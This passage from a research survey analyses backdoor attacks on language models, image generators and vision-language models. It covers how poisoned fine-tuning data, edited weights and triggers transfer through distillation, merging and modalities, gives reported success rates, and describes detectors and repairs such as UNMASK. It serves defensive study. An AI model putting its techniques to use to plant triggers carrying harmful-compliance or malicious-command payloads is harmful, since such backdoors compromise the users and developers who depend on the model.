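These inclusions affect the survey's conclusions. Hu and colleagues report that active attacks succeed between 60% and 90% of the time and suggest that this range reflects sensitivity to prompts, tasks and models. But the four attacks with a clean-accuracy figure all have listed success rates above 80% or 90%, and every lower rate comes from the other six. Much of the range may therefore come from putting different kinds of attack in one class. Even without this problem, the figures would be a weak basis for comparing classes, because they are the best results from separate papers with different goals.

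Other surveys also list attacks that plant nothing in the model. Zhou and colleagues list GCG, which searches for text that makes an existing model misbehave, as a pre-training backdoor. Hu and colleagues include a version of BoT that needs no training and instead searches for a suffix that makes an unmodified model skip its reasoning. A scan of the model's weights would find no trace of either method.

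### Seven cases on five axes

A scheme can record several features of each attack separately instead of forcing it into one class. The table records these features for one attack from each of seven groups: poisoned fine-tuning data, poisoned pre-training data, edited language models, text encoders, denoisers, poisoned prompts and trained reasoning models.

| Case | Attacker's access | What is changed | Trigger | Payload | Persistence |
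|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Can add fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning data | A topic | A slanted answer, or a refusal in BackdoorLLM | Clean fine-tuning removed most of the refusals in BackdoorLLM's simpler version |
| Agentic backdoor from web text | Can publish documents that enter the corpus | Pre-training data | A rare string or a family of file paths | A malicious shell command | Survived three clean training stages, most strongly in the largest model |
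| BadEdit | Has a copy of the finished model | A small share of the weights | A word | The attacker's label | Survived clean fine-tuning on two older models |
| Rickrolling | Can distribute an altered text encoder | Text encoder weights | Usually a lookalike letter | A different picture or an added attribute | Seldom needed, as developers rarely retrain the encoder |
| BadT2I | Controls the generator's training | Denoiser weights | An invisible character or a phrase | A patch, object or style | The patch survived ordinary fine-tuning |
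| BadChain | Can edit the prompt | Worked examples | A string or phrase in the question | A false step and a wrong answer | Lasts while the poisoned text stays in the prompt |
| BoT | Can fine-tune an open model | Adapter weights, through poisoned data | A short question, for example | An answer without reasoning | Further tuning may not remove it, according to Xu and Parhi |

TA² isn't in the table because it has no trigger as published.

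Entries in the persistence column are the hardest to compare because each depends on which later training the researchers tried, and a backdoor that survives one kind may not survive another. This may be why none of the schemes makes persistence a separate class.

Some entries under "what is changed" also involve two steps. Poisoned data has an effect only by changing the model's weights during training. By the time someone downloads the model, VPI, BadEdit and BoT are all backdoors in the weights, although attackers put them there in different ways.

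### Which axis predicts the defence

Classifying attacks by what the attacker changed best shows which defences can apply. If the attacker poisoned fine-tuning data, the developer can filter it before training. Xu and Parhi report that removing low-quality or suspicious examples can work well against VPI. If the backdoor is in an adapter, they describe a defence that looks for abnormal patterns in its weights, scans for suspicious phrases and then retrains the adapter on clean data. If the attacker edited the model or text encoder, the developer can compare it with the original. BadChain changes only the prompt, so the prompt is all that can be cleaned.

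Hu and colleagues' classes are less helpful for choosing a defence. They call both DarkMind and ShadowCoT passive, but DarkMind's rule is in a customised assistant's instructions and ShadowCoT's is in the weights, so deleting the instructions removes only DarkMind. The same defence also works on BadChain, which they class as active. Their associative class is still a useful reminder that checking a reasoning trace won't help if the model has skipped the reasoning.

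The defender's access matters as much as the attacker's. Cheng and colleagues divide defences into sample inspection, which looks for poisoned training examples or triggered inputs, and model inspection, which tries to diagnose or repair the model. They point out that the choice between them depends on whether the defender has the data, the model or both. The company that trained a model on poisoned data can search that data, someone who downloads the model usually has only the weights, and a customer who uses it through a website has neither the data nor the weights.

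Knowing what the attacker changed also isn't enough to predict whether a defence will succeed. In BackdoorLLM, the CleanGen defence almost eliminated refusal backdoors but not jailbreaking ones. The same attacks had planted both in the same model, so the difference came from the payload.

The type of trigger determines whether an input filter can help. A filter that looks for odd words may find an invented word but is unlikely to catch a trigger based on the prompt's topic or length. *Safety at Scale* describes DisDet, a detector for image generators that checks whether the starting noise looks normal. It could catch a trigger hidden in that noise but not a lookalike letter in the prompt, which leaves the noise unchanged.

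For choosing defences that limit what a model can do, the payload is a better guide than where the backdoor is stored. Isolating a coding agent or requiring approval for its commands works the same way whether a malicious command comes from poisoned web text, an adapter or edited weights. Neither defence would stop a chatbot from giving slanted answers, because it can do so without issuing commands.

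## Whether backdoors transfer between models and model types

Which other models a backdoor puts at risk depends on what "transfer" means. An attacker might rebuild the same method for another system, train another model on the same poisoned data, or rely on a finished backdoor passing from one model to another. A trigger that works in text might also have a counterpart in images. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Defences also have to transfer, because a detector designed for one kind of model may fail on another.

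### Rebuilding a method for another system

Researchers have applied data poisoning to more types of models than any other backdoor method, starting with image classifiers and later including language models and image generators. They still have to choose a new trigger, payload and loss for each system.

Weight editing has similarly spread between model types. BadEdit, EvilEdit and TWIST apply much the same algebra to a language model, a denoiser and a text encoder, respectively. The attacker still has to calculate a new edit for each model, because each one represents the trigger with different numbers.

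Masked diffusion language models are a useful test of whether methods carry over, because they write text but generate it somewhat as an image generator makes a picture. Most language models add one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts every blank at once, fills in some of them and repeats. To train one, developers hide each token of a known answer with probability ρ and penalise the model for failing to restore it:

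$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j\,\text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,z)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the full answer and z is the answer with some tokens hidden. Dividing by ρ stops lightly masked answers from counting for less than heavily masked ones. If ρ is 0.2, the model has to restore about 2 tokens in every 10, and dividing by 0.2 gives those 2 tokens the weight of 10.

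Two attacks from 2026, BadDLM and ShadowMask, exploit this masking. ShadowMask changes the end point of the masking process from all blanks to a mixture of blanks and trigger tokens, which resembles image attacks that hide a trigger in the starting noise. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models backdoored with these attacks, and every model had an attack success rate of at least 87%. The payloads included malicious code and compliance with harmful requests. Backdoors therefore don't depend on a model writing from left to right. However, both attacks change the training process, so these results aren't evidence that an outsider could plant such a backdoor just by contributing data.

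Rickrolling and BadT2I use teacher-student training to plant backdoors, and Wang and colleagues use it as a defence, to repair a backdoored masked diffusion model. The teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored model, which behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. The student receives the same prompts with the trigger added and learns to give the teacher's normal answers.

Some methods work much less well in a new system. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests a BadNets-style trigger, a small white square in the corner of the picture, on four models that answer questions about images. With one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on every model. Using a fixed word in the question as the trigger instead succeeded 100% of the time. Zhong and colleagues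 suggest that the model's image-processing part gives almost the same output with or without the square, so the rest of the model has little to learn from.

### Reusing the same poisoned data

An attacker who publishes poisoned data may not know which model somebody will train on it. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested whether data chosen for one model also works on others. They first showed that, with the same model, trigger, payload and number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used.

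To find strong sets of poisoned examples, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct hundreds of times, each time with a different small set. They then trained a small model to predict a set's success from its text, used it to rank a much larger number of sets, and tested only the most promising. In the smaller version of their experiment, this raised success from an average of 4% for random sets to 72% when the payload was a refusal, from 39% to 92% when it was replacing the answer with a destructive command, and from 28% to 67% when it was agreeing to harmful requests.

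They then used sets chosen on LLaMA-3-8B to poison nine other models, without choosing new sets for each one. The best of ten chosen sets did better than the best of ten random ones on six of the nine models for refusals, six for harmful compliance and four for the command.

This is weak evidence that the advantage carries over. If the chosen sets were no better than random ones on a new model, they would still win on six or more of nine models about 25% of the time, ignoring ties. Four wins out of nine suggest no advantage for the command. The comparison measures only whether a good choice of poisoned data for one model is also a good choice for another. It doesn't measure whether the poisoned data works on the new models, because a random set can plant a backdoor too.

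Even on the original model, the success of the chosen sets depended on how the model was trained. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and updated the weights using all the examples at once, the attack success rate fell to 0%. When they used the same data in small batches, as developers usually do, some runs reached 71%. A failure on another model might therefore be due as much to the training run as to the model.

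Repeating the search on the new target gave better results. On Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights that the researchers could access only through a fine-tuning service, the search found a set that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. It also beat random selection on a code-writing model, by 67% to 47%, and on a shopping agent, by 91% to 84%. The selection method transfers more reliably than the data it selects, but it requires many fine-tuning runs on the target or a similar model.

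Zhong and colleagues' comparison gives more direct evidence about reusing poison. When they placed the white square at random instead of in the corner, the same kind of poisoned data had very different effects:

| Model | ASR, VQAv2 questions about colour | ASR, GQA questions about colour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 86.92% | 87.36% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 78.54% | 0.51% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 2.06% | 0.51% |
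| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 2.96% | 0.23% |

The fixed word worked on all four models with both VQAv2 and GQA, two collections of questions about pictures. Poisoned data with an easily learned trigger can therefore backdoor many models, but a trigger that is hard to notice may work on one model and fail on a closely related one.

### Passing a backdoor to a student model

Distillation trains a smaller or cheaper model, the student, to imitate another model, the teacher. In one common form, the student copies the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For a set of prompts D, training minimises

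$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The sum covers only prompts in D, so if none of them contains anything connected with the trigger, the student never has to match the teacher's hidden behaviour.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored teachers into LLaMA-2-7B-Chat using Alpaca, a clean public instruction dataset. Five of the teachers came from BackdoorLLM and the sixth from Rando and Tramèr's work on poisoned human feedback. Each teacher's backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

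| Backdoor | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (one word) | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA (any of several) | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA (several together) | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper (date) | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI (topic) | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

None of the backdoors clearly transferred to the student. The largest gap between its compliance with triggered and untriggered requests was 3 percentage points, or nine requests out of 300. The first five rows are weaker evidence because those teachers complied with at most 36.7% of triggered requests, which left less backdoor behavior to transfer. BackdoorLLM reported an average of about 84% for the same attacks on this model, but it used different requests and scoring. The last row is stronger evidence because the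 backdoor worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and almost disappeared in the student.

De Muri and colleagues think this happens because the triggers are rare. The trigger tokens appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, because attackers usually choose unusual tokens to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident.

#### Why some triggers survive distillation

The team then designed a trigger from several tokens that are each common but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never occurs in the distillation prompts, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each token slightly changes the teacher's probabilities, and the student copies those changes.

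Suppose the payload is to answer in French and the trigger has three parts. With no part in the prompt, the teacher's odds of starting in French are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that each part multiplies those odds by 10. One part alone then raises them to 1 to 100, so the teacher still nearly always answers in English. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can still learn the effect of each part. If the three effects multiply in the student too, the full trigger raises its odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance of French, even though it has never seen all three parts together.

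An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any part of the trigger, then gradually put them back. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they restored more of these prompts, and most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one part of the trigger. The attack therefore benefits when a model reacts slightly to an incomplete trigger, which attackers usually try to avoid.

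The table shows results for this kind of trigger with two payloads and three pairs of models.

| Payload | Teacher → student | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | LLaMA-2 7B → LLaMA-2 7B | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Harmful compliance | LLaMA-2 7B → Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
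| Answering in French | LLaMA-2 7B → LLaMA-2 7B | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Answering in French | Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Answering in French | LLaMA-2 7B → Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred from LLaMA-2 to Mistral at least as well as it did between two copies of LLaMA-2. The harmful-compliance backdoor didn't transfer, because the trigger made no difference to the Mistral student. That student complied with about a fifth of harmful requests, but this may come partly from Mistral itself, since an unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with most harmful requests in BackdoorLLM.

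The difference may arise because French words are almost absent from the answers in an English distillation set, so even a small shift towards them is distinctive. But a harmful answer uses much of the same language as a helpful one. The student may therefore learn to be more compliant in general, as the Qwen student seems to have done, without linking this to the trigger.

The attacker also has to predict which prompts the user will distil on. In one test with LLaMA-3 models, the researchers chose the trigger for Alpaca, and students distilled on Alpaca complied with 23.9% of harmful requests. The rate was only 7.8% for students distilled on real conversations and 8.9% for those distilled on coding tasks. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10%, so the two lower rates show no transfer. When the researchers prepared triggers for all three sets, the rates were 16.9% for Alpaca,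 59.9% for the conversations and 36.9% for the coding tasks. However, the attacker doesn't always need to know the exact set. In the main tests, with the best way of choosing a trigger for each case, the backdoor often transferred to students distilled on other sets too.

All of this assumes the student copies the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's written answers would receive a much weaker signal, since those answers rarely show the payload.

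### Merged models and shared components

A backdoor can also reach a new model when someone reuses a backdoored model's weights, for example by averaging them with the weights of other models trained from the same base model. Averaging with one clean model halves the weight change that carries the backdoor, and averaging with nine leaves a tenth of it. A strong backdoor might survive the first merge but not the second. The outcome can't be predicted from these fractions alone, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

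A backdoor in a shared component moves with it intact, but may not work where the component is reused. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical versions of CLIP, which classify a scan or tissue sample by comparing the image with a text description of each possible class. A hospital can adapt such a model by learning a "prompt", here a short list of numbers placed before each class name, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The attacker trains this prompt together with a faint noise pattern added to the image, so that the model assigns images with the pattern to the class the attacker wants.

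The researchers moved the backdoored prompt and its trigger to a different medical model without retraining either, then compared the attack's success rate with that of an attack made for the new model. On chest X-rays, the success rate of attacks moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP was less than 10 percentage points below that of attacks made for BioMedCLIP. Attacks moved the other way became much weaker.

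BioMedCLIP may be easier to backdoor. In the same paper, an ordinary BadNets attack on the learned prompt succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on BioMedCLIP and 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. If so, the direction of transfer depends more on the receiving model than on the source.

Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models of tissue samples, gave about the same results in both directions, but the results varied between datasets. On one dataset, the backdoor lost almost none of its strength, but the transferred prompt noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. A hospital that tested the prompt before using it could reject it for its lower accuracy without suspecting a backdoor.

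None of these experiments transferred a backdoor from a language model to an image generator. The closest link between the two is a shared text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both include the language model T5-XXL, so a poisoned copy could in principle end up in either generator. In the tests on those generators, however, the researchers designed the backdoor for image generation from the start. A backdoor that makes a language model write a harmful answer wouldn't necessarily change its encodings in a way that makes the generator produce the attacker's picture. The generator's other, clean encoders could also weaken the attack.

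#### Which kind of transfer is limited

In their survey of reasoning backdoors, Hu and colleagues say that the attacks they call passive have limited transferability in real-world settings because they need carefully designed triggers and access to training or customisation data. These requirements affect how easily an attacker can repeat a method against another target, not whether a finished backdoor would pass from one model to another.

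Read that way, the statement is partly right. BadDLM and ShadowMask show that researchers can rebuild backdoor attacks for a very different kind of model, but they still needed to control its training. The statement does not extend to all transfer between model families. Ordinary backdoors weakened during distillation even within one family, while the French backdoor kept most of its strength when transferred from LLaMA-2 to Mistral.

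### Triggers in text and pictures

If a model accepts both text and pictures, an attacker can put a trigger in either one. BadSem, an attack by Zhong and colleagues, instead uses a mismatch between them. It activates when the question doesn't fit the picture, for example when it asks about a red curtain and the curtain is white. The model answers normally when they match, as when the question is about a red bus and the bus is red.

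The attacker can create a mismatch by changing either the question or the picture. Zhong and colleagues trained models on one kind of change and tested them on the other. The table gives the average ASR over four models.

| Training examples | Type of mismatch | VQAv2, same kind → other kind | GQA, same kind → other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures | Colour | 97.8% → 96.7% | 93.7% → 69.1% |
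| Edited pictures | Object | 97.1% → 98.7% | 93.2% → 96.2% |
| Edited questions | Colour | 100.0% → 86.6% | 99.9% → 56.5% |
| Edited questions | Object | 99.8% → 87.2% | 99.7% → 85.2% |

Models trained on edited pictures still responded to edited questions, at rates ranging from 40.2% to 99.6% across all the tests. The figure of more than 98.7% given in the paper's introduction describes only the object attack on VQAv2, where 98.7% is the average.

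The scoring also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Each question and picture could have several mismatched versions, and Zhong and colleagues counted a success if at least one of them produced the payload. If questions had more possible edits than pictures, the edited questions would have more chances to succeed, which could explain some of the difference between the two directions.

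The trigger in these results is a relationship between the text and the picture, and it stays the same whichever one the attacker edits. The results therefore don't show that a word can turn into a visual trigger. The models also learned a fairly specific relationship. After they learned to react to one type of mismatch, such as a wrong colour, the other type activated the payload in at most 21% of cases.

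#### When the text trigger does most of the work

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *When One Modality Rules Them All* that when an attack uses triggers in both the text and the picture, the text trigger usually accounts for nearly all of the effect. The team, which is not the one that studied masked diffusion models, backdoored InstructPix2Pix, an image editor based on Stable Diffusion, so that a visual trigger in the input picture and a word or phrase in the prompt would both lead to the attacker's image.

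They generated pictures with no trigger, with each trigger alone and with both. For each case, they calculated a score v, which is higher when the output looks more like the attacker's image than the correct one. The share of the effect due to the image trigger is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

where I and T show which triggers are present. The first bracket is what the image trigger does alone, and the second is what it adds when the text trigger is already there. The share for text works the same way. Over 18 training set-ups, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, compared with 0.00 to 0.14 for the image.

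They call this "backdoor modality collapse". The model can still learn an image trigger. When they trained models with only image triggers, the attack succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% with only text triggers. The text trigger dominated even in the half of the 18 set-ups where the training data also included examples with just the image trigger, which gave the model a chance to learn it separately.

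The team also calculated an interaction score, the second bracket minus the first. It was always negative, which they interpret as the triggers being redundant or interfering with each other. Both brackets can be calculated from the published share and interaction score. In one set-up where the image trigger was a pair of glasses, its share was 0.12 and the interaction was −0.217. This means the glasses raised the score by about 0.23 on their own, but by only about 0.01 when the text trigger was present. Across all 18 set-ups, adding the image trigger to the text trigger changed the score by between −0.003 and 0.07. This looks like redundancy rather than interference, because the text trigger alone already produced almost the full effect.

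Wang and colleagues suggest that text triggers dominate because they are easier to learn, and that subtle image details may get lost during training. Their choice of task could also contribute. On clean examples, the model had to reproduce a photograph of a face, including any glasses, and could do so without the text, which only described the photograph. An image trigger therefore conflicted with normal behaviour more than a text trigger did. Tests on real editing instructions would show whether text triggers still dominate when the model needs the text too.

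Zhong and colleagues' results fit the general pattern, since a word worked far better as a trigger than a white square. But a trigger that blended a second picture into the whole image succeeded more than 97% of the time in all their tests. An image trigger's visibility seems to matter as well as its type.

### Detectors on other kinds of model

Wang and colleagues adapted seven detectors built for other kinds of model to masked diffusion language models, where the detectors did badly. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of clean prompts, so one that guessed at random would also catch about 5% of triggered prompts. The table shows results for BadDLM on two models with four payloads.

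| Detector | What it looks for | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Masked likelihood | Tokens that the model finds improbable | 39% to 80% |
| ONION | Words that make the text less natural | 12% to 51% |
| STRIP | Answers that stay the same when the input changes | 0% to 7% |
| ConfGuard | Unusual confidence while the model writes | 0% to 7% |
| UNMASK | Tokens that control the answer but don't fit the prompt | 95% to 100% |

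UNMASK, the team's own detector, caught an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts across both attacks, while the best of the adapted detectors caught 54.8%.

ONION transfers easily in one sense, because it examines the prompt with a separate language model and doesn't need the suspect model. Its results depend on how strange the trigger looks, whatever kind of model receives it. Methods based on how the suspect model generates text are harder to transfer. For example, a rule about confidence from one word to the next doesn't fit a masked diffusion model, which fills in many positions at once and in no fixed order.

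UNMASK takes advantage of this way of writing. It hides each prompt token in turn and measures how much the model's first prediction of the answer changes. It also checks whether the rest of the prompt makes the token more likely:

$$\text{independence}=\frac{m}{m+c}$$

Here c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when everything is hidden. Suppose m is 0.001 for both an ordinary word and a trigger. If the ordinary word fits its context, c might be 0.1, which gives an independence score of about 0.01. If the trigger doesn't fit, c might be 0.0001, which gives a score of about 0.91. UNMASK multiplies this score by the token's effect on the answer. In a prompt about Paris, the word "Paris" may affect the answer strongly, but its independence score will usually be low because it fits the context.

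After UNMASK identified the trigger, the teacher-student repair used 512 clean prompts to reduce the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. The detector also found triggers that were ordinary words or contained several tokens. It would probably do worse against a trigger based on length or meaning, because hiding one token would change little.

The detector relies on predicting a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Most language models don't do this, so it can't be applied to them directly, however accurate it is on models that do.

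The effectiveness of a defence can also vary between similar models. Khan and colleagues repaired backdoored medical prompts by training a new prompt on clean images and keeping it away from the infected one. Against the same attack on the same set of COVID X-rays, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% for MedCLIP but only from 100% to 54.4% for BioMedCLIP.

### Attacks and model size

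Larger models may be more vulnerable to BadChain and poisoned pre-training but harder to attack with BadEdit, though the evidence for each of these claims is uneven.

Backdoor success rises most with model size when the pre-training data is poisoned, since the agentic backdoor from web text worked far more often in larger models. But Souly and colleagues' simpler payload needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, so size may matter more when the payload is complicated and has to survive later training.

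For BadChain and BadEdit, the apparent trends with model size come mostly from comparing models that also differ in other ways, and they largely disappear when only LLaMA-2 models are compared.

In some poisoned fine-tuning experiments, attacks also worked better on larger models. With VQAv2, the randomly placed white square had a 2.06% success rate on the smaller Qwen2-VL model and 78.54% on the larger one, though with GQA it failed on both. Muhamed and colleagues found that random sets of two poisoned refusals had an average success rate of 16% on Kimi-K2.5, while random sets of four averaged 4% on the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B. Both models were trained with 200 clean examples, but the training methods differed, so size may not be the only cause.

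Poisoning and BadChain depend on the model learning the hidden rule from examples, which larger models are often better at. In editing, the attacker uses a formula to calculate the change to the weights, so success may depend more on how well the formula suits the model than on the model's size. That would explain why SteerEdit succeeded on LLaMA-3-8B, where BadEdit had barely worked.
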